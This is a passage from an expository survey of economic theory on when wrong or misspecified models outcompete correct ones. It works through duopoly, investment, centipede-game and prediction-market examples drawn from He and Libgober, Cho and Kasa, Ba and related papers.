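Residents with the correct model can tell situations A and B apart, because every pair of actions has a different success rate in A than in B. In their best equilibrium, they all play 2 in A, earning 0.30, and 3 in B, earning 0.40. If the situations are equally common, they average 0.35.

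In situation A, residents already earn the commitment payoff. But in situation B, an agent committed to action 1 would earn more than they do, because the opponent's best reply is action 2, which gives the committed agent 0.50.

A dogmatic entrant that always plays 1 gets this advantage in B. But in A, residents reply to action 1 with action 3, and the entrant earns only 0.10. Its average is 0.30, less than the residents' 0.35. Always playing 2 earns 0.30 in A and 0.14 in B, and always playing 3 earns 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B, so both also average less than the residents. A dogmatic entrant could also choose different actions against different opponents, but He and Libgober show that whichever action it would play against an opponent who plays 3, it averages no more than 0.325 in at least one set of equilibria.

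Suppose an entrant has two hypotheses, and in both, success depends only on its own action. Both are false, because the opponent's action also matters. Under the first, actions 1, 2 and 3 succeed with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, which are the true rates in situation A after a resident has chosen its best reply. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.14 and 0.40, which are the corresponding rates in situation B.

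In situation A, an entrant who believes the hypothesis made for A plays 2. Residents reply with 2, and the entrant succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as it expected. An entrant who starts with the hypothesis made for B plays 1 and expects to succeed 50 per cent of the time. Residents reply with 3, and it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The hypothesis made for A predicts that rate for action 1, so the entrant switches to it.

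The same correction happens in situation B. An entrant that starts with the hypothesis made for A plays 2 and expects a success rate of 30 per cent, but residents reply with 3 and the rate is 14 per cent. This rate fits the hypothesis made for B, so the entrant adopts that hypothesis, plays 1 and earns 0.50. Entrants average 0.40 over the two situations and residents average 0.35, so under the replicator dynamic the ratio of entrants to residents grows by a factor of 0.40/0.35 = 1.14 per generation, as long as entrants remain rare.

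He and Libgober's Theorem 1 generalises both parts of the example:

1. If correct residents earn less than the commitment payoff in at least one situation, some entrant model beats them in every equilibrium, whatever the frequencies of the situations, as long as all of them occur.
2. If the situations differ enough in the commitments they reward, there are frequencies at which no dogmatic model beats the correct residents in every equilibrium.

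The winning entrant in the theorem has one illusion-of-control hypothesis for each situation. This requires finitely many actions and situations, and data that let agents tell the situations apart. For residents, every pair of actions must produce different data in different situations. Entrants must be able to tell from the data that they are wrong when they choose the commitment meant for another situation.

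The theorem's second part depends on how often each situation occurs. In the example, if situation B occurs more than two thirds of the time, the dogmatic entrant that always plays 1 earns more on average than the residents, because its gain of 0.10 in B outweighs its loss of 0.20 in A. A dogmatic entrant can also earn more than residents with the correct model when the situations differ only slightly. If the true slope of demand is sometimes 1 and sometimes 1.001, an entrant certain that it is 0.5 still earns more than they do.

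The theorem shows that a winning wrong model exists, but not how likely anyone is to think of one. Constructing the entrant in the example requires knowing how residents reply to each action in each situation. He and Libgober acknowledge that they don't explain which errors arise, and that something may filter out implausible ones before selection on payoffs begins.

An earlier version of their paper studies a more natural error, projection bias. Two firms each receive a private forecast of demand before choosing how much to produce, and entrants overestimate how similar the rival's forecast is to their own. If the entrants already know how strongly output affects the price, this bias lowers their profits. After a high forecast, they expect the rival to produce a lot, so they limit their own output.

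But He and Libgober find that the same bias, overestimating how similar the forecasts are, raises the entrants' profits if they have to learn the effect of output from prices. The entrants expect the rival's output to vary with their own forecasts more than it does, so they attribute price changes to larger changes in output than occurred. They conclude that output has little effect on the price, and so they produce more aggressively. Underestimating the similarity raises profits when the entrants know the effect of output and lowers them when they have to learn it. Whether an error will spread therefore depends on what else the agent has to learn.

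### The opponent has to notice

In all these examples, the entrant gains only because residents change their behaviour when they meet it. If residents cannot recognise entrants, and so produce 4 against everyone, the entrant that believes the slope is 0.5 settles at an output of 5.33, sells at 2.67 and earns 14.2. Its mistake now lowers its earnings by 1.8 per season instead of raising them by 2.

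He and Libgober explain why no entrant can earn more than residents who know the game and how others behave, provided that there is only one situation and agents never know which group an opponent belongs to. Members of both groups then face the same mix of opponents, and each must choose one action for all of them. The residents already choose the best such action. Heifetz and colleagues likewise cite several earlier papers that find unbiased preferences are stable when nobody can observe them.

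An entrant can gain even if residents don't always recognise it. Suppose they recognise it with probability *q* and otherwise produce 4, and the entrant commits to a single output. An output of 6 earns 18 with recognition and 12 without it, so it gives the entrant an advantage only if *q* is above two thirds. But a smaller output can give it an advantage at any positive *q*. The best output is (8 − 2*q*)/(2 − *q*), which is 4.11 if residents recognise the entrant one time in ten. That entrant earns 16.01, an advantage of less than 0.1 per cent, so selection would be very slow. If residents recognise it half the time, its best output is 4.67 and it earns 16.33.

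*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) reports a similar result from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya. Even a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player has only one best reply, can become unstable if players very occasionally see a signal that fully reveals the opponent's preferences. But Pardo shows that if the signal reveals almost nothing, all strict Nash equilibria are stable however often players see it, so how much a signal reveals can matter more than its frequency.

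Heifetz and colleagues also study noisy signals, in a game much like the duopoly. Each player sees the other's bias plus a random error of limited size, and the population still doesn't converge to unbiased behaviour. The limit on the error matters because it lets players tell at least some biased opponents from unbiased ones. Heifetz and colleagues could not extend this result to games in general, because games with noisy signals often have many equilibria, and different equilibria can lead to opposite conclusions.

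For the entrant to gain, residents must respond to it as well as recognise it. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Cournot behaviour can persist if players have "blind" beliefs, meaning they expect the usual output from any opponent, but not if everyone looks for signs of the opponent's type. In the duopoly, a resident who stays at 4 against an entrant committed to 6 earns 8, while one who cuts back to 3 earns 9. Cutting back also raises the entrant's earnings from 12 to 18. The entrant would die out if all residents refused to adjust, but each resident earns more by adjusting.

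Another objection is that an impostor could do even better than the mistaken entrant. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, argues that if a visible bias is an advantage, appearing biased while pursuing one's true interests is a greater one. In the duopoly, a seller who knew the true demand but looked like an entrant would face a rival output of 3, produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, compared with 18 for a sincerely mistaken seller. As impostors spread, residents would find that apparent entrants produce less than 6 on average, and would reduce their own output by less in response. The signs of a bias would then have to evolve along with the bias itself, in which case, according to the slides, "all bets are off".

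This objection matters more if residents identify entrants by a label, which impostors can copy. If residents instead respond to a seller's record of past output, an impostor has to keep producing 6 to maintain that record, and so earns only 18. Heifetz and colleagues note that players can also reach an equilibrium without observing each other's preferences, by adjusting to each other's behaviour over repeated play. A mistaken seller with a long-standing rival may therefore not need a label.

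### Not fragile does not mean safe

He and Libgober find that the correct model is not fragile against any other model when payoffs depend only on one's own action, because there is then no opponent to influence. This holds whether or not its competitors learn.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a model avoids being fragile if it does as well as the entrant in just one equilibrium. The correct model in the two-option problem meets this standard because in one equilibrium its holders have learned the true success rate. In another, they give up on the risky option and can earn less than a dogmatic agent. The condition in Theorem 1 that residents can always tell the situations apart rules out such cases, since residents who choose the safe option get the same payoff whether the risky one is good or bad.

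The theorem's result about dogmatic entrants has the same limitation. In the game with three actions, a dogmatic entrant might consider actions 1 and 2 equally good against an opponent who plays 2. In one equilibrium, it plays 2 in situation A and 1 in situation B, and the residents' best reply is 2 both times. It then averages 0.40, as much as the entrant that learns. The correct model is not fragile against this entrant, because whichever action the entrant prefers against an opponent who plays 3, there is also an equilibrium in which it averages 0.30 or less. But the dogmatic model would still spread in a population that happened to be in the equilibrium where it averages 0.40.

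## How a wrong model's success depends on how common it is

A seller who is certain that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, when the true figure is 1, earns 18 against a resident with the correct model. Residents earn 16 against each other, so the wrong model spreads. But as it becomes common, its holders meet each other more often. They then face rivals who sell more, and they infer a different demand curve because they see different prices.

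### The mistaken sellers take over

Suppose every seller now holds the wrong model. Each still raises its output until the price equals half that output. If two of them produce *a* each, then 12 − 2*a* = *a*/2, so each produces 4.8 at a price of 2.4 and earns 11.52. From a total output of 9.6, they infer an intercept of 2.4 + 0.5 × 9.6 = 7.2, compared with the 7.5 that the first entrants inferred. The new belief again predicts the average price exactly.

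A correct seller who arrives alone in this population does badly. Its opponents learned their belief from each other, and they reply to an output of *x* with 7.2 − *x*/2. The correct seller replies to an output of *y* with (12 − *y*)/2. Both sellers are making these replies only when the correct seller produces 3.2 and its opponent 5.6, at a price of 3.2. The correct seller then earns 10.24, less than the 11.52 that the others earn from each other, so it dies out. Selection has cut average earnings by 28 per cent, and they do not recover when a single correct seller arrives.

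The equilibrium conditions that He and Libgober use also give the earnings at shares in between, if the price shocks are normally distributed:

| Share with the wrong model | Intercept they infer | They earn | Correct sellers earn | Average of all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 7.50 | 18.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 25% | 7.41 | 16.11 | 14.34 | 14.78 |
| 50% | 7.33 | 14.42 | 12.84 | 13.63 |
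| 75% | 7.26 | 12.90 | 11.48 | 12.54 |
| Near 100% | 7.20 | 11.52 | 10.24 | 11.52 |

Sellers with the wrong model earn about 12 per cent more than sellers with the correct one, however common the wrong model is. Under the replicator dynamic, the wrong model grows from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in about 40 generations. Average earnings fall as it spreads, because each seller with the wrong model gains less than its rivals lose.

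Small errors also lead to a believed slope of 0.5. He and Libgober point out that if entrants can misjudge the slope only slightly, those who underestimate it do best against correct residents. By the same formulas, this continues after each takeover, with entrants who believe in a slightly lower slope earning more than the residents as long as the residents believe in a slope above 0.5. Average earnings fall to 15.4 when everyone believes in a slope of 0.9 and to 14.3 at 0.75. The process stops at 0.5 because no output earns an entrant more than 11.52 against residents with that belief.

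All sellers would benefit if they shared the opposite error and were certain that the slope is 2, because each would produce 3 and earn 18. But a single correct seller would then produce 5 and earn 25, as its opponent would cut back to 2. In this market, selection therefore removes a shared error that raises earnings and keeps one that lowers them.

An entrant could slowly spread through the low-earning population, though not with the correct model, if it produced 4.8 against residents, as they do, and 3 against its own kind. It would earn 11.52 against residents and 18 against its own kind. Possajennikov (2004), in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*, finds that when players know each other's preferences, only efficient symmetric outcomes can be stable. But that result concerns preferences, which don't need support from data. A seller who believes in a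 straight, falling demand curve always produces less when its rival produces more, so no belief of that kind would make it choose 4.8 against 4.8 and 3 against 3.

### A model that fails when rare and succeeds when common

In the duopoly, the wrong model has the advantage at every share. He and Libgober also construct a game in which the advantage changes sides, which they call a stability reversal. Two models A and B show one if both of these conditions hold:

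1. When nearly everyone holds A, its holders earn more than B's against opponents of either kind.
2. When nearly everyone holds B, its holders earn more on average than A's.

Their game has two partners who each invest 1 or 2. Productivity averages *b* times the total investment, and each partner receives productivity times its own investment, minus a cost *c* if it invests 2. With a true *b* of 1 and a cost of 5.5, the average payoffs are:

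| Own investment | Partner invests 1 | Partner invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which investing 1 always earns more. Agents who know the game invest 1 with everyone and earn 2 from each other.

Holders of the wrong model are certain that productivity averages *b* times the total investment, minus 6. They learn *b* from what they see. The 6 doesn't exist, so they need an inflated *b* to explain the productivity they observe. If all their data come from a total investment of *T*, they infer

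$$b=1+\frac{6}{T}$$

The lower the investment they see, the more they overestimate what another unit would add.

Suppose first that nearly all agents hold the correct model. An agent with the wrong model then meets partners who invest 1. If it invests 2, the total is 3 and it infers a *b* of 3. It then expects 2 × (9 − 6) − 5.5 = 0.5 from investing 2 and 6 − 6 = 0 from investing 1, so it keeps investing 2. It earns the expected 0.5, while correct agents earn 2. If it invested 1 instead, it would soon switch, because it would infer a *b* of 4 from the total of 2 and expect 6.5 from investing 2.

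Two holders of the wrong model rarely meet, but when they do, both invest 2 and earn 2.5. A correct agent who meets one of them earns 3. Correct agents therefore earn more than holders of the wrong model whether their partner is correct (2 versus 0.5) or wrong (3 versus 2.5), which is the first condition.

Suppose that nearly everyone holds the wrong model. They invest 2 with each other, see a total of 4 and infer a *b* of 2.5. Against a partner who invests 2, they expect 2 × (10 − 6) − 5.5 = 2.5 from investing 2 and 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 from investing 1, so they keep investing 2. When they meet a correct agent, who invests 1, they expect to lose 2.5 by investing 2 but only 1 by investing 1. So they invest 1, and both earn 2. Holders of the wrong model average 2.5 and correct agents 2, which is the second condition.

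Agents with the wrong model have unintentionally become conditional cooperators. They hold back from agents with the correct model only because they expect to lose 1 by investing with them. They actually earn 2, but such matches are too rare to change their belief.

He and Libgober say that the wrong model needs a critical mass. With these payoffs and normally distributed noise, the two models earn the same when the wrong one has a share of 39.9 per cent. Below that share the wrong model dies out, and above it the wrong model takes over, which raises average earnings from 2 to 2.5. Holders of the wrong model invest 2 with everyone when their share is below 16 per cent, and invest 2 only with each other when it is above 43 per cent. In between, neither habit lasts, because each produces data that lead them towards the other, so they must invest 2 in some of their matches with correct agents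 and 1 in the rest.

### Why beliefs have to change

Two dogmatic models can't produce a stability reversal. Their holders' beliefs are fixed, so the same equilibrium behavior is possible in each kind of match at any population share. The shares affect only how often each kind of match occurs. If holders of A earn more than holders of B against both kinds of opponent, they also earn more against any mixture of the two.

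In the investment game, if the wrong model's holders were permanently certain that *b* is 3, they would invest 2 with everyone. Even in a population made up almost entirely of such agents, they would earn 2.5 and a correct newcomer would earn 3. If they were permanently certain that *b* is 2.5, they could invest 2 with each other and 1 with correct agents. They would then never earn less than correct agents, and could slowly spread from any starting share. Learning holds the wrong model back when it is rare, because an agent who first estimates *b* at 2.5 and meets only correct partners sees higher productivity than it expected, raises its estimate and begins to invest at a loss.

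A reversal is also impossible in a decision problem. An agent that knows the truth already earns the most that anyone can, so a wrong model cannot overtake it by becoming common. If agents learn only from their own experience, the shares don't affect their data either. (Pooled records are different. The two groups that swapped between 10 and 90 per cent of the population were in a decision problem, but both had wrong models.)

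He and Libgober prove the slightly stronger result that, even in a game, there is no reversal against agents who know the truth if the wrong model's holders believe their best action doesn't depend on what the opponent does. Once common, such agents choose the same action against everyone. An agent with the correct model can choose its best reply to that action, so it earns at least as much as they earn from each other. This argument doesn't apply to the wrong model's holders in the investment game, because they act differently toward partners who invest than toward partners who don't.

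### When both models survive

A model can also do well when rare and badly when common. The dogmatic seller with the illusion of control always produces 6 and earns 18 against a correct resident, as does the seller who believes in a slope of 0.5. But when two dogmatic sellers meet, they produce 12 between them, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing. A correct seller who meets one of them still earns 9. If *p* is the share of dogmatic sellers, they earn 18(1 − *p*) on average and correct sellers earn 16(1 − *p*) + 9*p*. These averages are equal when *p* is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The share of dogmatic sellers rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above.

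He and Libgober call such a point a stable population share. Both models earn the same there, and after a small change in the shares, whichever model has become too common earns less. Their own example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each can stop the game or let it go on. The sum of the payoffs grows with every move, but a player who goes on loses if the other then stops. A version with six moves has these payoffs:

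| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | −3 | 5 |
| First player stops at move 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | −1 | 7 |
| First player stops at move 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Second player stops at move 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 6 |

Two players with correct models get nothing. The second would stop at move 6, so the first would stop at move 5, so the second would stop at move 4, and so on back to the start.

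The wrong model is a form of coarse reasoning that the economist Philippe Jehiel introduced in 2005. Agents with this model know the payoffs but assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at each of its moves. If opponents go on twice and stop at their third chance, a coarse reasoner estimates the probability of stopping at one third. At move 5 it expects 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 1 = 4.33 from going on and 4 from stopping, so it goes on. The opponent then stops at move 6, and the coarse reasoner gets 1.

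Each player is equally likely to move first or second. In the equilibrium where play lasts longest, coarse reasoners average 5 against each other. A correct player stops just before a coarse reasoner would, and so averages 6.5 while the coarse reasoner averages 2.5. That is still more than the zero that correct players get against each other. If *q* is the share of coarse reasoners, they average 2.5 + 2.5*q* and correct players average 6.5*q*. These are equal when *q* is 62.5 per cent, which is the stable share. Everyone then averages about 4.1, compared with zero if all were correct and 5 if all were coarse.

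He and Libgober's general formula for the stable share of coarse reasoners is

$$1-\frac{\ell}{g(K-2)}$$

where *K* is the number of moves, *g* is the growth in the sum of payoffs per move and ℓ is what a player loses by going on just before the other stops. (In the example, *K* is 6, *g* is 2 and ℓ is 3.) Longer games and faster growth favour coarse reasoning. With ten moves instead of six, its share would be 81 per cent.

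The result depends on which equilibrium the population is in. In another equilibrium, coarse reasoners stop immediately, so they never see what would have followed, and they earn zero, just as correct players do. The result also depends on the payoffs. In a variant called the dollar game, a player gets nothing whenever the other one stops. With six moves, correct players earn 0.5 against each other and 5.5 against coarse reasoners. Coarse reasoners earn nothing against correct players and 3 against each other. Correct players therefore earn more on average whatever the share of each type, and average earnings fall from 3 to 0.5 as selection removes the wrong model.

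### If selection does not wait for learning

All of these calculations rely on He and Libgober's assumption that agents learn much faster than the population shares change. It comes from earlier work on the evolution of preferences, including Sandholm (2000), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*. His players choose between two actions, A and B, and each has a fixed personal bias towards one of them. They switch actions as soon as it suits them, while selection slowly changes the mix of biases. If *x* is the share of players who choose A, then as long as behaviour changes smoothly,

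$$\dot x=\frac{x\,g(x)}{1-\Lambda f}$$

where *g*(*x*) is the rate at which A would grow if selection acted on actions directly, *f* is the density of players who are indifferent between the actions, and Λ is the amount by which wider use of A raises its payoff relative to B.

If Λ is negative, as when an action becomes less attractive the more people choose it, behaviour changes more slowly than it would under direct selection. If Λ is positive, each player who switches gives others a reason to follow. As Λ*f* approaches 1, the speed of change grows without limit and a large part of the population switches at once. Slow, steady selection can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour without any outside event.

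Sandholm also finds that when players adjust at a limited speed, the results approach those of the original model as the limit rises. This is somewhat reassuring, but it applies only to games with two actions and to biases that data cannot change.

When agents learn, the relative speeds of learning and selection can decide which model survives. Suppose that 60 per cent of the agents in the investment game hold the wrong model, but they have so far met only correct agents and believe that *b* is 3. If they learn before selection acts, they infer a lower *b* and stop investing 2 with correct agents. They then earn 2.3 while correct agents earn 2, and they take over. If selection acts first, they invest 2 with everyone and earn 1.7 while correct agents earn 2.6. Under the replicator dynamic, their share falls to 50 per cent after one generation and 37 per cent after two. That is below the critical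 mass, so the wrong model dies out even if its holders learn everything they can from then on.

Learning may also never converge. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, prove that it converges in a class of one-dimensional problems, but their result does not cover two groups that learn from each other while selection changes their sizes.

Even when learning settles, it may settle on any of several equilibria. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, describes this as the main obstacle to a general theory of how preferences evolve, since a type that earns different amounts in different equilibria has no single fitness for selection to act on. He avoids the problem by giving players slightly inaccurate signals of each other's biases, which leaves only one equilibrium in the two-action games he studies. The centipede game has no such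 signals, so the coarse reasoners' stable share of 62.5 per cent holds only if the population stays in the equilibrium where play lasts longest.

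## Selecting by prediction and selecting by payoff

The selection discussed so far acts on what agents earn. But people and machines also choose between models by checking which one predicts the data better. Whether the two methods lead to the same result depends on how predictions affect payoffs.

### A market that pays for accuracy

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. One trader is certain that the chance is 45 per cent, and another that it is 90 per cent. Before each toss, they buy claims that pay out on heads and claims that pay out on tails. A trader with logarithmic utility splits its money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to them, whatever the claims cost. Each head therefore halves the first trader's wealth relative to the second's (0.45/0.9), and each tail multiplies it by 5.5 (0.55/0.1). After 70 heads and 30 tails, the first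 trader's wealth has grown about fourteenfold relative to the second's.

A Bayesian comparing the two beliefs would do the same calculation, with probabilities in place of shares of wealth. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is 0.127 for the first trader's belief and 0.154 for the second's, so the first trader ends up with almost all the money.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that this result does not depend on logarithmic utility. It holds more generally in complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible event. Two traders *i* and *j* in such a market trade until their marginal utilities of consumption satisfy

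$$\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_j'(c_j)}=k\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\beta_i}\right)^{t}\frac{P_j}{P_i}$$

where *k* is a constant that reflects their initial wealth, β is a trader's discount factor, and *P* is the probability that the trader assigned in advance to everything that has happened up to time *t*. If *j* predicts better, *P*_j/*P*_i grows without limit. When total consumption is bounded, *i*'s marginal utility must then grow without limit too, which means that *i*'s consumption shrinks to nothing.

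The formula also shows that patience can outweigh accuracy. If the trader who believes in 90 per cent has a discount factor of 0.98 and the other has 0.95, the less accurate trader takes over because it saves more. Blume and Easley show that selection can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, a trader who overestimates the return on the only available asset may save more than a well-informed one and end up richer.

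### The same coin with a different payoff

Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, use the same coin and the same two beliefs, but their players earn 1 for each correct guess. A player who believes the chance of heads is 45 per cent guesses tails and earns 0.3 on average. A player who believes it is 90 per cent guesses heads and earns 0.7. A guess depends only on whether the believed probability is above one half, whereas the size of a bet in the market depends on the exact probability. The 90 per cent belief therefore earns more, even though it fits the coin worse, because it is on the same side of one half as the true probability.

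The advantage of the player who puts the chance of heads at 90 per cent depends on the stakes. If a correct guess of tails paid 3, guessing tails would earn 0.9 on average and guessing heads 0.7. That player would still guess heads. The player who puts the chance at 45 per cent would still guess tails, and would now earn more.

At the original stakes, a Bayesian who considers both beliefs possible becomes certain of 45 per cent and earns 0.3. Massari and Newton conclude that players with a different learning rule could invade a population of such Bayesians. Their own rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by *e* raised to the payoff of the action that hypothesis recommends. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 90 per cent by about 2.7, and each tail divides them by the same factor, so the learner settles on 90 per cent. This amounts to selection by payoff inside a single learner.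 The rule is easy to apply here because the toss does not depend on the guess, so the player always knows what the other guess would have earned. A seller who charges 2, however, does not find out what it would have earned by charging 10.

Another way to improve on Bayes' rule is to update more cautiously. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024), the learner moves only part of the way to the Bayesian belief after each observation, and its steps get smaller over time. Its predictions converge to those of the best-fitting mixture of its hypotheses, while a Bayesian's converge to those of the best single hypothesis. For the coin, the best mixture puts weight 4/9 on 45 per cent and 5/9 on 90 per cent, which gives heads a probability of exactly 70 per cent. At these weights, a full Bayesian update would lower the weight on 45 per cent from 0.44 to 0.29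 after heads and raise it to 0.81 after tails, and these changes cancel out on average. A learner that takes small steps therefore stays close to the mixture, but a Bayesian takes the full step every time and eventually becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis.

The cautious learner guesses heads and earns 0.7. It would also take nearly all the wealth from either of the original traders in the market. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2020) proves more generally that a trader who under-reacts to news never loses all its wealth to a Bayesian with the same information. So even a market that rewards accuracy need not favour Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is wrong.

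There is still a case for judging models by fit. Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Pick a Model if You Must*, shows that three requirements, together with a continuity condition, leave expected log-likelihood as the only possible criterion, which is equivalent to choosing the model with the smallest divergence:

1. Removing other models from consideration does not change the choice between the two that remain, if at least one of them was acceptable before.
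2. If one of two models is exactly right and the other is wrong, the rule picks the right one.
3. Extra observations that all the models predict equally well make no difference.

Selection by payoff violates the second requirement, because a player who believes the chance of heads is 90 per cent earns exactly as much from guessing heads as one who knows it is 70 per cent. But that requirement does not cover choices between two wrong models. There, the argument for selecting by likelihood depends on the other requirements, which a learner that cares only about its earnings might reject.

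### Learners that reach the truth at different speeds

Learners who all eventually reach the truth can still earn different amounts along the way. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, count one bias as more harmful than another if it leads to lower true expected payoffs in every decision problem. Their model assumes that learners do not influence the data they receive.

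Suppose a project is either good or bad, with equal probability, and each report about it is right 80 per cent of the time. One learner gives favourable reports their proper weight but unfavourable reports only five sixths of it. A second learner gives every report a tenth of its proper weight. After a single report, whether favourable or unfavourable, the first learner's belief is closer to the correct one, so it does at least as well in every decision.

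After many reports, the second learner does better because it still favours whichever conclusion most of the reports support, as an unbiased learner would. The first favours "good" once 45 per cent of the reports are favourable, so it is more likely to mistake a bad project for a good one.

Frick and colleagues measure the difference with an efficiency index. For each true state θ, they look for the mix of signals that would leave the learner unable to tell the states apart, and ask how far that mix is from the true distribution of signals μ_θ:

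$$w=\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\nu}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\parallel\mu_\theta)$$

Here ν ranges over the mixes that fit both states equally well according to the learner's model. If learners eventually find the truth, their chance of making a wrong choice after *T* signals falls roughly like *e*^(−*wT*). In the example, the index *w* is 0.223 for the learner that underweights everything and 0.164 for the one that slightly discounts bad news, so each extra signal cuts their chance of error by about 20 per cent and 15 per cent respectively.

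The learner that gives every report a tenth of its weight has the same index as an unbiased one. Frick and colleagues prove that only biases that distort the strength of all evidence equally leave the index unchanged. With enough signals, even an extreme bias of this kind therefore does less harm than a tiny bias of any other kind.

In this setting, no biased learner can do better than a correctly specified one. But if learners are also unsure how the signals work, some biased learners do better because they are quicker to discover the fact that matters for their payoff. Selection that acts before learning has finished could then favour a wrong model, even though nobody's actions affect the data or anyone else's payoff.

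### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In Cho and Kasa (2017), in *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, beliefs do affect the data. The price of an asset depends on its current dividend *z*ₜ and on the price people expect in the next period:

$$p_t=\delta z_t+\alpha E_t p_{t+1}+\text{noise}$$

On average, a share ρ of the dividend carries over to the next period. δ, α and ρ are constant. Two forecasters assume that the price is some multiple β of the dividend. One thinks that β is constant, so each new observation changes its estimate less as its records grow. The other thinks that β drifts, so it keeps reacting to recent data and its estimate never settles. A policymaker averages their forecasts, weighting each by the Bayesian probability of its model, and overlooks the effect of its own forecast on the price.

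A forecast based on β makes the true multiple δ + αρβ. If everyone used the constant model, its estimate would converge to δ/(1 − αρ), where forecast and outcome agree. Suppose that the constant model has reached this value, and that the drifting model's estimate is currently 0.1 higher. If αρ is 0.95, the errors depend on the weight that the policymaker gives to the drifting model:

| Weight on the drifting model | Rise in the true multiple | Constant model's error | Drifting model's error |
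|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.0905 |
| 50% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0525 |
| 90% | 0.0855 | 0.0855 | 0.0145 |

The drifting model predicts better once its weight exceeds 1/(2αρ). Above that weight, the policymaker's belief in drift produces drift that seems to confirm the belief. The weight can exceed 1/(2αρ) only if αρ is greater than one half, which is the condition on feedback. With the values Cho and Kasa use for asset prices (α = 0.96 and ρ = 0.99), the critical weight is about 53 per cent.

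Below the critical weight, the constant model predicts better and gains weight, so either model can stay dominant for a long time. But the constant model loses dominance more easily. An unusual run of shocks occasionally distorts its estimate, and the drifting model adapts faster, gains weight, and then starts to affect prices itself. Cho and Kasa prove that, as the assumed drift becomes very small, the share of time the policymaker spends almost certain of the drifting model approaches 100 per cent. The constant model would have reached the stable solution if the policymaker had never considered an alternative.

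The size of the damage also depends on the assumed drift, and the drifting model is more likely to win when it does less damage. In simulations of 2,000 periods that started from even odds, the drifting model had won by the end in more than 80 per cent of runs when the assumed drift was very small, and in about 60 per cent when it was fifty times larger. The price was 13 per cent more volatile under the drifting model with the small drift, and 93 per cent more volatile with the large one.

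Cho and Kasa point out that Bayesian updating of the two weights has the same form as the replicator dynamic, with likelihood in place of payoff. The result therefore resembles the duopoly, where a seller with a wrong belief gained by changing its rival's output. Here the wrong model gains weight by making prices harder for the other model to predict.

Cho and Kasa suggest testing the model in use against a fixed statistical standard and replacing it only if it fails. A rival model then can't replace it just by fitting slightly better. In the limit of very small drift, the policymaker would use each model half the time, an improvement on using the drifting model almost always.

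### Which wrong models survive a comparison

Ba studies an agent that acts on one model at a time. The agent compares this model with a rival on the same data and switches when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the rival model divided by their probability under the current model. A model persists against a rival if there is a positive probability that, from some point on, the agent always uses that model.

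A wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true one. According to Ba, it must meet two conditions:

1. It has a self-confirming equilibrium that is stable, in the sense that an agent who only ever used this model would have a positive chance of eventually taking only the equilibrium's actions.
2. Its prior gives the hypotheses that support such equilibria a total probability greater than one divided by the switching threshold.

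The second condition protects the model from bad luck early on. Suppose the prior gives probability *m* to a hypothesis that correctly predicts the results of the equilibrium actions. As long as the agent keeps to those actions, the model as a whole assigns the data at least *m* times their true probability. A rival model can fit the data better than the truth by chance, but the probability that its likelihood ever reaches *c* times the true one is at most 1/*c*. With a threshold of 10 and an *m* of one half, the rival's likelihood must be at least 5 times the true one, so the agent has at most a 20 per cent chance of ever switching.

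The seller who always charges 10, certain that demand has an intercept of 7 and a slope of 1/2, meets both conditions. The true demand line fits the seller's records equally well, so the Bayes factor stays at 1 and the seller never switches. Selection by payoff could remove this error. A belief in an intercept of 28 and a slope of 5/2 leads a seller to the best price but predicts sales badly, so a comparison of fit would quickly remove it.

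The condition on the prior can favour a simple wrong model over a correct one. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a correct model spreads its prior evenly over twenty hypotheses, only one of which supports a stable equilibrium. That hypothesis gets 5 per cent, which is too little. If a wrong model has only two hypotheses and one supports such an equilibrium, that hypothesis gets 50 per cent, which is enough. In an application to the media, Ba finds that a crude two-sided view of politics can replace a more complex correct one among people who overlook bias in reporting. In another application, overconfidence can survive comparison with any rival model, but underconfidence cannot for a wide range of parameters. Making people more willing to switch isn't a reliable remedy, because they would also abandon correct models more easily.

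These results assume that each model has finitely many hypotheses. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) considers models with a continuum of hypotheses and data that the agent does not influence. If only one of the two models contains the truth, the wrong one never persists. If both contain the truth, the agent may still abandon one of them for good.

In one example, a worker has two performance measures that both average zero. The worker's models predict averages of *q*(*c* − *d*) and *q*(*q* − *c*), where *q* is ability, *c* is circumstances and *d* is a known constant. Both predictions are zero if ability is zero, whatever the circumstances, or if *q* and *c* both equal *d*. One model allows only low ability, including zero, and the other allows only high ability, including *d*, so each can explain the results exactly.

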